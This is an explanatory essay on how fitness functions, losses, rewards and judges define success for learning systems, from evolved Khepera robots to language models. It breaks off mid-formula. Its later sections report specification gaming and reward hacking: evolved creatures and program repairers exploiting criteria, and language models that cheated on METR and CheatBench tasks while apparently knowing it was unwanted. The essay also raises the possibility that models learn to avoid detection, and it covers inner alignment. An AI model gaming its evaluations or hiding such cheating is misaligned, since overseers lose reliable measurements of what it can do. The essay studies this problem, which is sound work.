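# Where the Goals and Success Criteria of Artificial Learning Systems Come From

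## How do learning machines measure success, and who chooses the measure?

A learning machine is a computer system that acquires its behaviour through trial and correction. Its builder writes a rule for judging which variants, outputs or actions are better, and a procedure that keeps changing the machine so that better results become more common, whereas the programmer of a pocket calculator specifies what the machine must do in every case. The rule is the machine's success criterion, and its name differs between branches of the field. Researchers who breed robot controllers with evolutionary algorithms call it a fitness function. Those who train neural networks on examples call it a loss, which measures error, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning, the machine acts and then receives a number called the reward, and training aims to increase the long-run sum of rewards.

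A person usually chooses the criterion before any learning happens. The choice matters to engineers because a poor criterion produces a poor machine. It also interests philosophers and cognitive scientists, who ask whether a system that improves by somebody else's standard can have goals of its own or understand anything about its task. Both groups need to know what criteria are used in practice, some of which can be written on one line.

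### Vary, evaluate, retain

Nearly all learning machines repeat some version of the same loop. The system produces variants (of itself, its answers, or its actions), something scores them, and the variants with better scores have more influence on the next round. The scoring gives the changes a direction. Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, note that a population whose members reproduce at random only drifts.

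The loop is easiest to see in evolutionary robotics, where variation, evaluation and retention are separate operations. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, ran the whole process on a physical robot at a time when almost everyone else was using simulations. Their machine was the Khepera, a disc 55 mm across with two wheels and eight infrared proximity sensors, six on one side and two on the other. It lived in a closed loop of corridor, about 80 by 50 cm on the outside and only 8 to 12 cm wide. A small neural network (a set of simple units whose connection strengths, or weights, determine how inputs become outputs) turned the sensor readings into wheel speeds. The weights came from a genetic algorithm, which worked like this:

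1. The computer draws 80 lists of random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Each list, or chromosome, holds the weights and thresholds of one network, roughly twenty numbers in all.
2. The computer loads one list into the network, and the robot drives for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds each, or 24 seconds.
3. At every action the computer calculates a score from the wheel speeds and sensor readings. The average over the run is that chromosome's fitness. Random wheel speeds for five seconds then move the robot somewhere else, so that the next candidate does not start in the spot where its predecessor got stuck.
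4. When all 80 have had their turn, the computer hands out offspring by lottery, with better odds for fitter chromosomes.
5. The offspring, so far plain copies, pair off at random. With probability 0.1 a pair swaps everything after a randomly chosen cut point, which is known as crossover.
6. Each number in each chromosome then has a 0.2 chance of shifting by a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction. This is mutation. The new 80 replace the old 80, and the process returns to step 2.

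The lottery in step 4 goes by the name of roulette-wheel selection. Chromosome $j$ with fitness $f_j$ wins each draw with probability

$$p_j = \frac{f_j}{\sum_k f_k}$$

If four candidates have fitness scores of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, each one's chance in a draw is its share of the 0.60 total, or 50, 25, 17 and 8 percent. In four draws, the best candidate will have two offspring on average, and the worst will probably have none. Floreano and Mondada rescaled the scores first, which changes the odds but not the principle. Testing eighty candidates for 29 seconds each takes a little under 39 minutes, which matches the time they report for a generation. A hundred generations took about 65 hours.

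Each controller's weights stay fixed during its 24 seconds, so only the population improves. Each trial also returns just one number for 80 actions, which doesn't show which of them was the mistake. In *Evolutionary robotics*, a chapter for a university course, Wahde (2007) identifies this as the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which earlier actions deserve praise or blame. He thinks evolutionary algorithms suit this problem because a designer often knows what a robot should do without knowing how it should do it.

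### What one formula rewards

Floreano and Mondada's score for a single action was

$$\Phi = V\,(1-\sqrt{\Delta v})\,(1-i)$$

Here $V$ is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, $\Delta v$ is the difference between their signed speeds, and $i$ is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. All three range from 0 to 1.

| What the robot does | V | Δv | i | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still in the open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
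| Spins on the spot at full speed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives straight at a wall that is still out of range | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Is about to hit that wall | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cruises quickly, curving slightly, near nothing much | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.576 |

The last line is 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1). Each factor rewards a behavior the designers wanted and discourages a failure they feared. Without $V$, the robot could avoid obstacles most safely by staying parked. Without the second factor, it could score perfectly on $V$ by turning its wheels at full speed in opposite directions while going nowhere. The third factor keeps it off the walls. The square root penalizes even slight departures from straight motion, so a difference in wheel speed of only 0.04 lowers the score by a fifth.

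Floreano and Mondada also chose to multiply the factors. If they had averaged them, a robot standing still in the open would have received two thirds of the maximum score. With multiplication, a zero in any factor makes the whole score zero, but a partial failure can still leave a positive score. If the wheels turn in opposite directions at a fraction $s$ of full speed, then $V$ and $\Delta v$ both equal $s$, and the score in open space is $s(1-\sqrt{s})$, which peaks at about 0.15 when $s$ is 4/9. A robot that spins at moderate speed therefore scores higher than one that stands still or spins at full speed. Most of the early population did rotate in place, although random networks might well do that under any formula.

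The robot heading for the wall keeps scoring full marks until its sensors respond. *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, a later paper by Floreano and Mondada on the same machine, puts the sensors' range at 4 to 5 cm. At its top speed of 80 mm per second, the robot covers 24 mm between sensor updates, so it would have about two updates to react. The evolved robots never went that fast. The best of them peaked at 48 mm per second, even when evolution continued to the 200th generation, which Floreano and Mondada attribute to the slow updates and the narrow passages. This speed limit resulted from the formula combined with the sensors and the corridor, and was not written into the formula itself.

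By about the 50th generation, the best robots were making full laps without touching anything, and they consistently drove with the same side in front. The body is circular and the wheels turn equally well both ways, so the formula favored neither direction, but robots that led with the two-sensor side got stuck in corners and soon disappeared from the population. Floreano and Mondada compared the evolved robots with a Braitenberg vehicle, a classic hand-designed controller that connects sensors directly to motors. It stalls when two symmetrically placed sensors are equally active, because it slows both wheels by the same amount. The evolved robots did not stall, because connections between their two output units made each wheel command depend partly on the previous one.

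From all this Floreano and Mondada concluded that the experimenter's part had been "rather small", limited to the survival criterion and the overall structure of the network. That seems too modest. Their stated aim was a robot that explores while avoiding obstacles, and the formula contains no measure of exploration at all. Wheel speed and straightness stand in for it, and two people picked those stand-ins because they had a good idea of what an exploring robot looks like from the inside. (A system that scores well on such a stand-in without doing what the designer hoped for is engaged in what engineers now call specification gaming.)

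Two years later they took a much harsher view of their own experiment. In the homing paper Floreano and Mondada describe the formula as very precisely engineered, compare the work of writing it to tuning the objective of a supervised network, and concede that a robot evolved in this way can hardly count as autonomous, because the experimenter dictates its behaviour. Their remedy was to take something out. The new formula was

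$$\Phi = V\,(1-i)$$

with no factor for straightness. The robot now lived in a square arena with a light tower in one corner, a black patch of floor beneath it, and a simulated battery that ran flat after 50 actions unless the robot crossed the patch. After ten days and 240 generations, the best robot ranged around the arena at nearly full speed and turned back to the patch when about a tenth of its charge remained. The formula contains no term for the charger, and the robot earned nothing while sitting on it.

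The scoring explains why the robots evolved to recharge. The computer added up the score over a robot's life and divided by 150, the maximum number of actions it allowed. A robot that never recharged lived for 50 actions, so it could score no more than a third even with perfect driving. A robot that recharged could in principle reach 1, or about 0.7 given the real speeds and the size of the arena. The designers had expressed a preference for recharging through the battery, the patch on the floor and the divisor instead of putting it in the formula. The robot evolved its own means of satisfying that preference, including an internal signal that varied with its place in the arena. But when Floreano and Mondada added obstacles to the arena, almost 1,000 hours of evolution produced robots that could reach the charger from only a few starting positions.

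### How much the designer already knows

Those two formulas differ in degree, and roboticists have tried to put that difference on a scale. In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) surveyed the field, focusing on work with real robots. They sorted fitness functions into seven classes by how much knowledge of the solution the designer builds in beforehand.

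| Class | What the designer supplies | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The correct output for each of a set of inputs | Very high |
| Behavioural | Terms for how the robot should act, such as turning when its front sensors respond | High |
| Functional incremental | A series of criteria that starts with a simple skill and works up to the task | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | A mixture of terms for how the robot acts and terms for what it achieves | Moderate |
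| Environmental incremental | Surroundings that become harder as the robots improve | Moderate |
| Competitive and co-competitive | A contest in which other evolving robots determine the difficulty | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Only a measure of whether the robot completed the task | Very low |

Suppose the task is to collect objects and carry them to a nest. An aggregate fitness function counts the objects in the nest at the end of the trial. A tailored one might add a bonus for getting close to an object, but this assumes that closer is better, which is false in a building full of corridors. A behavioural function would reward the movements themselves.

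Nelson and colleagues put the 1994 formula in the behavioural class because it scores motor activity and sensor responses, not whether the robot got anywhere. They put the battery experiment in the same class, the second-highest on the scale, because wheel speed and sensor activity still describe how a robot acts, although the researchers who ran it thought of it as a move away from engineered criteria. The scale covers only the formula, so it leaves out whatever designers have put into the arena.

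An aggregate function is hard to use from the start because a random first generation will usually score zero. If objects are sparse and no controller can navigate, none will deliver anything, so every candidate ties and selection cannot favour any of them. Roboticists call this the bootstrap problem. Behavioural and tailored functions include extra terms largely to avoid it, and Nelson and colleagues found that these two classes account for by far the largest part of the research. They consider such functions too limiting for complex tasks, where the functions mostly optimise strategies that a human has already thought of. As a compromise, they propose using a tailored function until the robots succeed occasionally, then switching to plain success or failure and letting the robots compete with one another.

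The evidence for that proposal was limited. The most complex evolved behaviours in 2008 combined three or four simpler ones. One of these experiments used a fitness function fairly selective for a known solution, and the others used functions with relatively little built-in knowledge. Much of the work on simple homing and avoidance, by contrast, used elaborate formulas. These few cases suggest that complex behaviour does not require elaborate criteria, but Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that failed attempts mostly go unpublished.

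The phrase "very low" in the last row refers to knowledge of the solution. A designer who scores a machine by counting objects in a nest leaves the method entirely open but still fixes the goal. Machines lower in the table have more room to find their own methods, but the designer still chooses the task.

Floreano and Urzelai offer a different scheme with three separate scales. The first runs from explicit to implicit, depending on how many constraints the designer imposes. The second runs from functional to behavioural. A functional score measures the inner workings that cause behaviour, such as the rhythm of the leg controller, while a behavioural score measures the effects of behaviour, such as the distance a walking robot covers. Despite the name, a behavioural score like distance is nearer to what Nelson and colleagues call aggregate. The third scale runs from external to internal, according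 to whether the robot could measure its own score. Distance travelled is external if measuring it takes an overhead camera, while motor current and the signal from a bump sensor under the belly are internal. Floreano and Urzelai imagine a legged robot whose score is the sum of its motor activity and a term for keeping its belly off the floor. This score needs no outside equipment and transfers to other robots, but it might well produce machines that move their legs without walking anywhere.

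The 1994 formula is fully internal because it uses only wheel speeds and proximity readings, which are available on board. So a robot can in principle compute every term of a success criterion it had no part in choosing.

### Losses, rewards and judges

Outside robotics the commonest criterion belongs in the top row of the table. In supervised learning a person, or a data set that people produced, supplies the right answer $y$ for each input $x$, and the loss measures how far the model's outputs are from those answers:

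$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),\, y_n\big)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $f_\theta(x_n)$ for its output on the $n$th example, and $\ell$ for the penalty on that example. For classification, the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Large language models begin their training with the same penalty, and the "correct label" is the next word or word fragment in a text that somebody has already written.

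Training here does not proceed by random mutation. Because the loss is a smooth function of the weights, calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce it, and the computer moves all the weights a little that way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

A person also picks the step size $\eta$. Variation, evaluation and retention still happen, but in one calculation, and the criterion now determines which variants appear as well as which survive. This makes the method far more efficient than breeding. But it also requires a right answer for every example, which a designer doesn't have when the task is to drive around a cluttered room.

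Reinforcement learning handles that case. An agent observes a state, chooses an action according to its policy (its rule for acting), receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. It learns to increase the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. Suppose the agent can take 5 points now or follow a path that gives 10 points on the fourth step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the path is worth 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29, and the agent should wait. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it is worth 1.25, and the agent should take the 5. The rewards are the same in both cases, but the designer has changed what the agent should do by changing $\gamma$, which looks like a technical setting.

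Many reinforcement learners also estimate the value $v(s)$ of each state $s$, meaning the discounted reward they can expect from there onwards. After each step they compare the old estimate with what they have just found out:

$$\delta = r + \gamma\, v(s') - v(s)$$

If the agent expected 5, received no reward, and reached a state it values at 7, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the result is $0.9 \times 7 - 5 = +1.3$. The move went better than expected, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. Unlike the robots of 1994, this agent receives an evaluation of each individual action.

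Somebody still has to write the reward, and for many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a clear summary, nobody knows a formula for it. People can, however, compare two answers, and roboticists noticed early on that this kind of judgment can replace a formula. Nelson and colleagues describe "clicker" training, in which a human watches the robot and signals approval or disapproval. They observe that the trainer need not be able to define a fitness function but still relies on prior knowledge of how to do the task.

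Developers of language models do this on a large scale by training a second network, the reward model, to predict human choices. Annotators see two answers to the same request and pick one. The standard assumption, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two hidden scores:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B))}}$$

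Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 percent. Developers adjust the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability over all the recorded pairs. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 points to every answer's score would change nothing, and scores are meaningful only for comparing answers to the same request. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score higher. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is only reliable for answers like those the annotators saw.

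When a program can check an answer, no human comparison is necessary. The reward is 1 if the code passes its tests, the number matches the solution or a proof checker accepts the proof, and 0 otherwise. In the robotics survey's terms, this is an aggregate fitness function, and it has the same bootstrap problem. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 0.6 percent chance of containing any success to learn from. If it succeeds once in 20 tries, the chance is 96 percent. Checkable rewards therefore work best on a model that other training has already made fairly competent, an approach similar to the two-stage remedy that Nelson and colleagues proposed for robots.

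For tasks that no program can check and that are too numerous for human annotators, developers use another language model as the judge. It receives the answer, often with a written list of what to look for, and returns a score or a preference. The criterion comes partly from those instructions and partly from the judge's training, which is normally based on human text and human preferences. A single present-day language model may pass through most of these stages in turn, starting with next-word prediction and continuing with some mixture of preferences, checks and judges. It has no single criterion, such as $V(1-\sqrt{\Delta v})(1-i)$, that a critic could point to.

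### The choices outside the formula

A criterion never acts alone. Floreano and Urzelai list the sensors, the environment, the type of challenge, the controller's architecture and the genetic encoding as further determinants of what evolves, and add that their own analysis of fitness functions holds only when all these stay constant. Nelson and colleagues agree that designers bring in knowledge by such routes, though they regard the fitness function as the place where it is most explicit. Going through the experiments, one finds a designer's decision at each of these points:

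- The criterion itself, including how it combines repeated tests. Wahde compares taking a controller's average score over several trials with taking its worst. The worst score forces evolution towards controllers that cope everywhere.
- The environment. According to Wahde, Nick Jakobi and colleagues used a formula similar to the one from 1994 but dropped the factor $(1-i)$. In a sufficiently cluttered arena, a robot that bumps into things cannot keep moving, so the furniture did the work of the missing term. Starting positions belong here too, since a controller that always begins in the same place may learn only that place.
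- The representation, meaning the space of possible controllers. The evolved Khepera could escape from symmetrical corners because its designers had allowed connections between the output units. Without them, no amount of selection could have produced that particular solution.
- The sources of variation: the size and frequency of mutations, or, for a neural network, the training data and the model from which training starts. These may matter less than one would expect in robot evolution. Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, remark that almost any selection scheme or mutation operator, and even buggy code, can give interesting results.
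- The sensors and actions. Six sensors on one side gave the Khepera its front.

Wahde's example of a simulated cleaning robot shows several of these at once. The fitness measure is just the mean squared distance of the rubbish from the centre of the arena when time runs out. The robot's controller was a set of IF-THEN-ELSE rules that evolution could add to, and it was usually tested on five different arrangements of rubbish so that it would not memorise one. The robot and the objects were both round, so the objects kept slipping off to one side, and the robot evolved a method of pushing them in a zigzag, which Wahde presents as a real discovery. But the whole task depends on telling rubbish from walls, an ability that was built into the robot's sensors and does not appear in the fitness formula.

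### Who evaluates, and by whose standard

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Banafsheh Rafiee and Richard Sutton (2026) ask of each kind of AI system whether the agent can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the standards for that evaluation come from the agent or from outside. Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, so he is partly examining his own field. The paper starts from the enactive view of the mind, which holds that perceiving and thinking are skilled activities of an agent engaged with its surroundings. On that view, things can go well or badly for an organism because it must keep itself in existence, and its standards of success come from that need.

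Supervised learning fails on both counts, because the model cannot tell whether an output is right without a supplied label, and the labels are also the only standard. Rafiee and Sutton extend this to large language models, which they describe as imitating patterns in human data and relying on external signals to assess their output. Their argument rests on next-word prediction, and they do not discuss reward models or checkable answers separately. Training with reward models or checkable answers does give a language model feedback on its own attempts. By their reasoning about reinforcement learning, such a model should therefore partly meet the criterion for evaluation, but not the one for the source of the standard, since the annotators, the tests and the judge's instructions are all outside the model.

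Classical planning programs, which search for a sequence of steps to a stated goal, measure success by checking whether they have met conditions that a person specified, usually with a yes-or-no result. Control systems such as autopilots go further. They continuously compare their state with a target and can detect whether they are getting closer. But they assess only the present deviation, and an engineer still sets the target.

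Reinforcement learning comes out best. Rafiee and Sutton credit it with evaluating whole stretches of behaviour by their consequences, including delayed ones, so an agent can count a step away from the goal as good if it leads somewhere better. On their account, this captures an important part of what it means for things to go well or badly for an agent. But the reward function is still external, so the answer for reinforcement learning is yes to the first question and no to the second.

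The evolved Khepera is an awkward but useful case for this test because every term of its fitness function was measurable on board, yet no controller ever received its own score. The workstation used the scores to decide which chromosomes to copy, and the robot had no more access to them than a supervised network has to its labels. Rafiee and Sutton's first question is about whether a machine uses a measurement of its success to guide what it does, not whether it could make one.

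Rafiee and Sutton find partial exceptions on the second question, but no full one. Some researchers have given agents intrinsic rewards, which depend on the agent's own learning progress, and others have built agents that construct goals from their experience. Rafiee and Sutton count these as steps towards standards that are less rigidly fixed in advance, but judge that autonomy in the enactive sense, with norms that come from the agent's own organisation, "remains unrealized". They acknowledge that they have no test for it yet. They also leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest battery state, hardware integrity and learned competence as candidates.

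## Does training on a criterion produce the goal the designer had in mind?

A trained system can fail to have the goal its designer intended for three reasons. Perhaps no reward can express that goal. The designer may write a reward that expresses something else. Or the system may score well in training because it learned a different goal that earned the same reward there. People who debate whether machines "want" what they were built for often conflate these failures, although fixing one usually does little to fix the others.

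### Can a single reward express the purpose?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received at each step. The hypothesis was too imprecise to check easily until *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) worked out which preferences a reward can reproduce.

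They start from histories. A history is the whole sequence of what an agent observes and does, and a goal is a ranking of histories, or more exactly of lotteries over histories, since the world and the agent may both behave randomly. Write $A \succeq B$ when the holder of the goal likes lottery $A$ at least as much as lottery $B$. A reward expresses the goal if ranking lotteries by expected total reward gives the same order. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists exactly when the ranking obeys five axioms:

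- **Completeness.** For any $A$ and $B$, either $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$, or both. The holder may be indifferent but may not lack an opinion.
- **Transitivity.** If $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$.
- **Independence.** Mixing $A$ and $B$ with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
- **Continuity.** If $A \succeq B \succeq C$, then some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
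- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step $t$ in front of both $A$ and $B$ multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1.

The first four go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility $u$ for whole histories. That already yields a reward of sorts, because a designer could pay the agent the change in $u$ after each step. But the payment might then depend on everything that had happened so far, and whoever calculated it would need a perfect memory. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. With it,

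$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ placed before it. The reward $r(t)$ depends only on the latest step, which makes it a Markov reward in the jargon. The formula is the familiar discounted sum, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

David Abel and colleagues had already shown, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), that some tasks escape every reward of this kind. Imagine an agent that alternates between two rooms, each with a left and a right lever. The designer wants it to pull different levers in the two rooms and doesn't care which goes where. A reward that depends only on the current room and lever gives every policy a total with one term per room, so

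$$V(LR) + V(RL) = V(LL) + V(RR)$$

and the two good policies cannot both beat the two bad ones. The cure is to let the reward depend on the previous lever as well. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case involving risk. Chance hands the agent 0 or 1, and then the agent picks 0 or 1 for itself. If the designer penalises variance heavily enough, the agent should pick the opposite of what chance gave it, which again takes memory.

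Memory doesn't help with a safety budget. Suppose the designer wants the highest payoff that keeps the average safety score at zero or above. A risky course of action has a payoff of 1 and a safety score of −1, while a safe one has a payoff of 0 and a safety score of +1. An agent that takes the risky course with probability $p$ gets an average payoff of $p$ and an average safety score of $1-2p$, so the budget allows any $p$ up to one half.

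| Plan | p | Average payoff | Average safety | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin between risky and safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Always risky | 1 | 1 | −1 | No |
| The coin-toss plan, replaced by "safe" half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| The always-risky plan, replaced by "safe" half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The designer prefers the coin toss to constant risk, because only the coin toss keeps within the budget. After diluting both plans with the same amount of safety, the designer prefers the diluted risky plan, which now keeps within the budget too and pays twice as much. Independence rules out exactly this reversal. (Bowling and colleagues work a version with four histories and the same payoffs.)

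If the designer adds safety to the reward with some weight $\lambda$, no value of $\lambda$ singles out the plan the designer wants. The expected total is $p + \lambda(1-2p)$, which equals $\lambda + p(1-2\lambda)$, a straight line in $p$. The agent should therefore always take the risk when $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and never take it when $\lambda$ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every plan scores the same, including the reckless one.

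Hamidi and Deacon put the point in biological terms in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025). An animal that has to gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget may do best by foraging half the time, whereas under any scalar reward, some plan without randomness does at least as well as every other plan. The argument is sound, but it applies only to limits on averages, such as a cap on accidents per million miles, and not to rules that must hold in every run, such as a ban on driving through red lights. If the designer means the limit as a rule of the second kind, the agent in the example should never take the risky course, and any $\lambda$ above 0.5 ensures that.

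Their other argument, against completeness, is weaker. They take the ultimate goal of living things to be persistence, and they argue that organisms have evolved ways of persisting that nobody can rank. Grass, for example, is neither better nor worse than grasshoppers. They conclude that this goal allows no complete ordering, so no scalar reward can represent it. But completeness is a condition on one agent's preferences among the histories open to it, and grass never faces a choice between being grass and being a grasshopper. A bare survival test also orders outcomes, ranking viable above not viable with ties inside each class, and a reward of 1 for surviving can represent that ordering.

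A gap in someone's preferences differs from a tie. If two options tie, a slight improvement to one should settle the choice, but if they are incomparable, it may not. Designers can have such gaps. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as candidates, and their own example is a robot taxi that must trade off safety, timeliness and energy use. A designer who hasn't decided how much of one to give up for another has no complete ranking, and must make one up to write a reward.

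The reward numbers alone don't show whether the designer chose them wisely. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the words of a language and preferences to what the words mean. A reward of 7 means nothing until someone specifies how rewards add up and which behaviour the total favours. Two quite different sets of numbers can also favour the same behaviour.

### Does the written criterion match the purpose?

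Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the reward from any ranking that obeys their axioms. Designers have no such ranking, only a rough idea of success and a few quantities that a computer can measure. Those quantities can match the idea poorly in ways that only show up once a system optimises them.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolved programs and simulated creatures that met a criterion in ways their designers didn't intend. In 1994, Karl Sims wanted creatures made of connected blocks to move across simulated ground, so he scored their average speed over ten seconds. He got tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of which added a somersault to travel further. To prevent this, he had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

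Peter Krcah later tried to breed creatures that jumped. He scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, but some did well by being tall and standing still. So he switched to measuring how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. The next winners had a head of a few large blocks on a long thin pole. They kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole up. This improved the score almost tenfold without any jumping, so the corrected measure failed in much the same way as the first.

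Software tests can go wrong like this too. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs ran GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs other programs, on a faulty sorting routine. Their tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the routine always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

All of these are cases of specification gaming, also known as reward hacking when the criterion is a reward. Lehman and colleagues think it is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users. But they chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and people submit anecdotes because they are striking, so the collection can't show how often an ordinary fitness function fails.

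Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, reports Pan and colleagues' classification of how rewards go wrong. Some rewards measure the right things but weight them wrongly, as a taxi's reward might overvalue punctuality. Others measure a proxy for the right thing, as the 1994 Khepera formula used wheel speed to stand for exploration. Still others measure the right thing in too narrow a range of circumstances. More careful weighting helps only with the first kind of error.

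Thirty years after Sims's towers, the same mismatch interferes with measurements of strong language models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, summarises each one by its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed, both of which METR counts as cheating, and METR detected more of this than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. The time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

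| Scoring of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. The middle estimate is so imprecise because leaving out the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, which makes the largest figure hard to believe. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.) Choosing between the rows requires deciding what the people who set the tasks intended, which the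 automatic score doesn't measure.

In November 2026, METR published further measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities kept improving exponentially while models remained weaker at judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. There is less to train on where nobody can write a good criterion, which fits these results, although models may also do badly at such tasks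 because the tasks are hard.

Other groups now measure the gaming. The Center for AI Safety built a benchmark named CheatBench in response to a series of security incidents in which AI agents hacked or otherwise misbehaved in pursuit of their evaluation objectives. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates on the benchmark of 78 percent for Grok, 75 percent for Gemini and DeepSeek, 39 percent for Muse Spark 1.3 and 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The security company Gray Swan ran 25 other scenarios, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

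The two tests rank the models in roughly the same order but find different rates of cheating. The difference is unsurprising, since METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions also affect how often a model cheats. A spread from under 1 percent to over 60 percent suggests that heavy gaming is avoidable even when the training criteria are imperfect, and that what developers do about it matters. But low rates could also mean that models have learned to avoid detection. For this reason, METR warned in June that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer of these tendencies.

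These models differ from Sims's towers and from GenProg, which had no understanding of what sorting was for. METR examined the models' written reasoning and concluded in a 2025 progress report that they were aware their cheating was unwanted. Knowing the designer's purpose evidently isn't enough to make a system pursue it. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes curb the cheating.

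### Does the system pursue the criterion, or something that went with it?

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the two remaining gaps their usual names in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Outer alignment is the match between the designer's purpose and the criterion. Inner alignment is the match between the criterion and whatever goal the trained system has. The second gap can exist because training is a search over possible systems, and it may find one that itself searches, comparing options and picking those that score well on an internal objective. Training scores only the behaviour this objective leads to, so two systems with different objectives get the same score if they behave the same way.

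Hubinger and colleagues reserved the term for systems that carry out such a search with an explicitly represented objective. Under that definition, the question of inner alignment does not arise for the robot that returned to its charger if its network only turns sensor readings into wheel speeds.

Their main comparison is with humans. For a very long time, natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left more copies of their genes. Yet people want food, sex, friendship, status and children, and many use contraception. A taste for sugar went with getting enough calories when sugar was scarce, and it persists now that sugar is cheap and harmful. If the human case is representative, strong selection for one thing can produce minds that want other things and are clever enough to pursue them at the expense of what selection favoured.

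People disagree about how far the comparison applies to machines. Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that selection could only alter genomes, which set up a brain that then learned its values from experience, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour. He thinks training a network is more like the learning within one human lifetime. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly have wanted it, but a language model has been trained on text about graders, tests and rewards and could form a goal about them. The human case shows that selection for X can fail to produce a desire for X. It doesn't show how often that happens in a network, and because evolution had no purpose, it includes nothing comparable to a designer's intention.

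Alex Turner made a more mechanical argument in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). People speak of a reinforcement learner as maximising reward, as if reward were something it looked forward to. In the simplest method of training a policy $\pi_\theta$ by reward, the update after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

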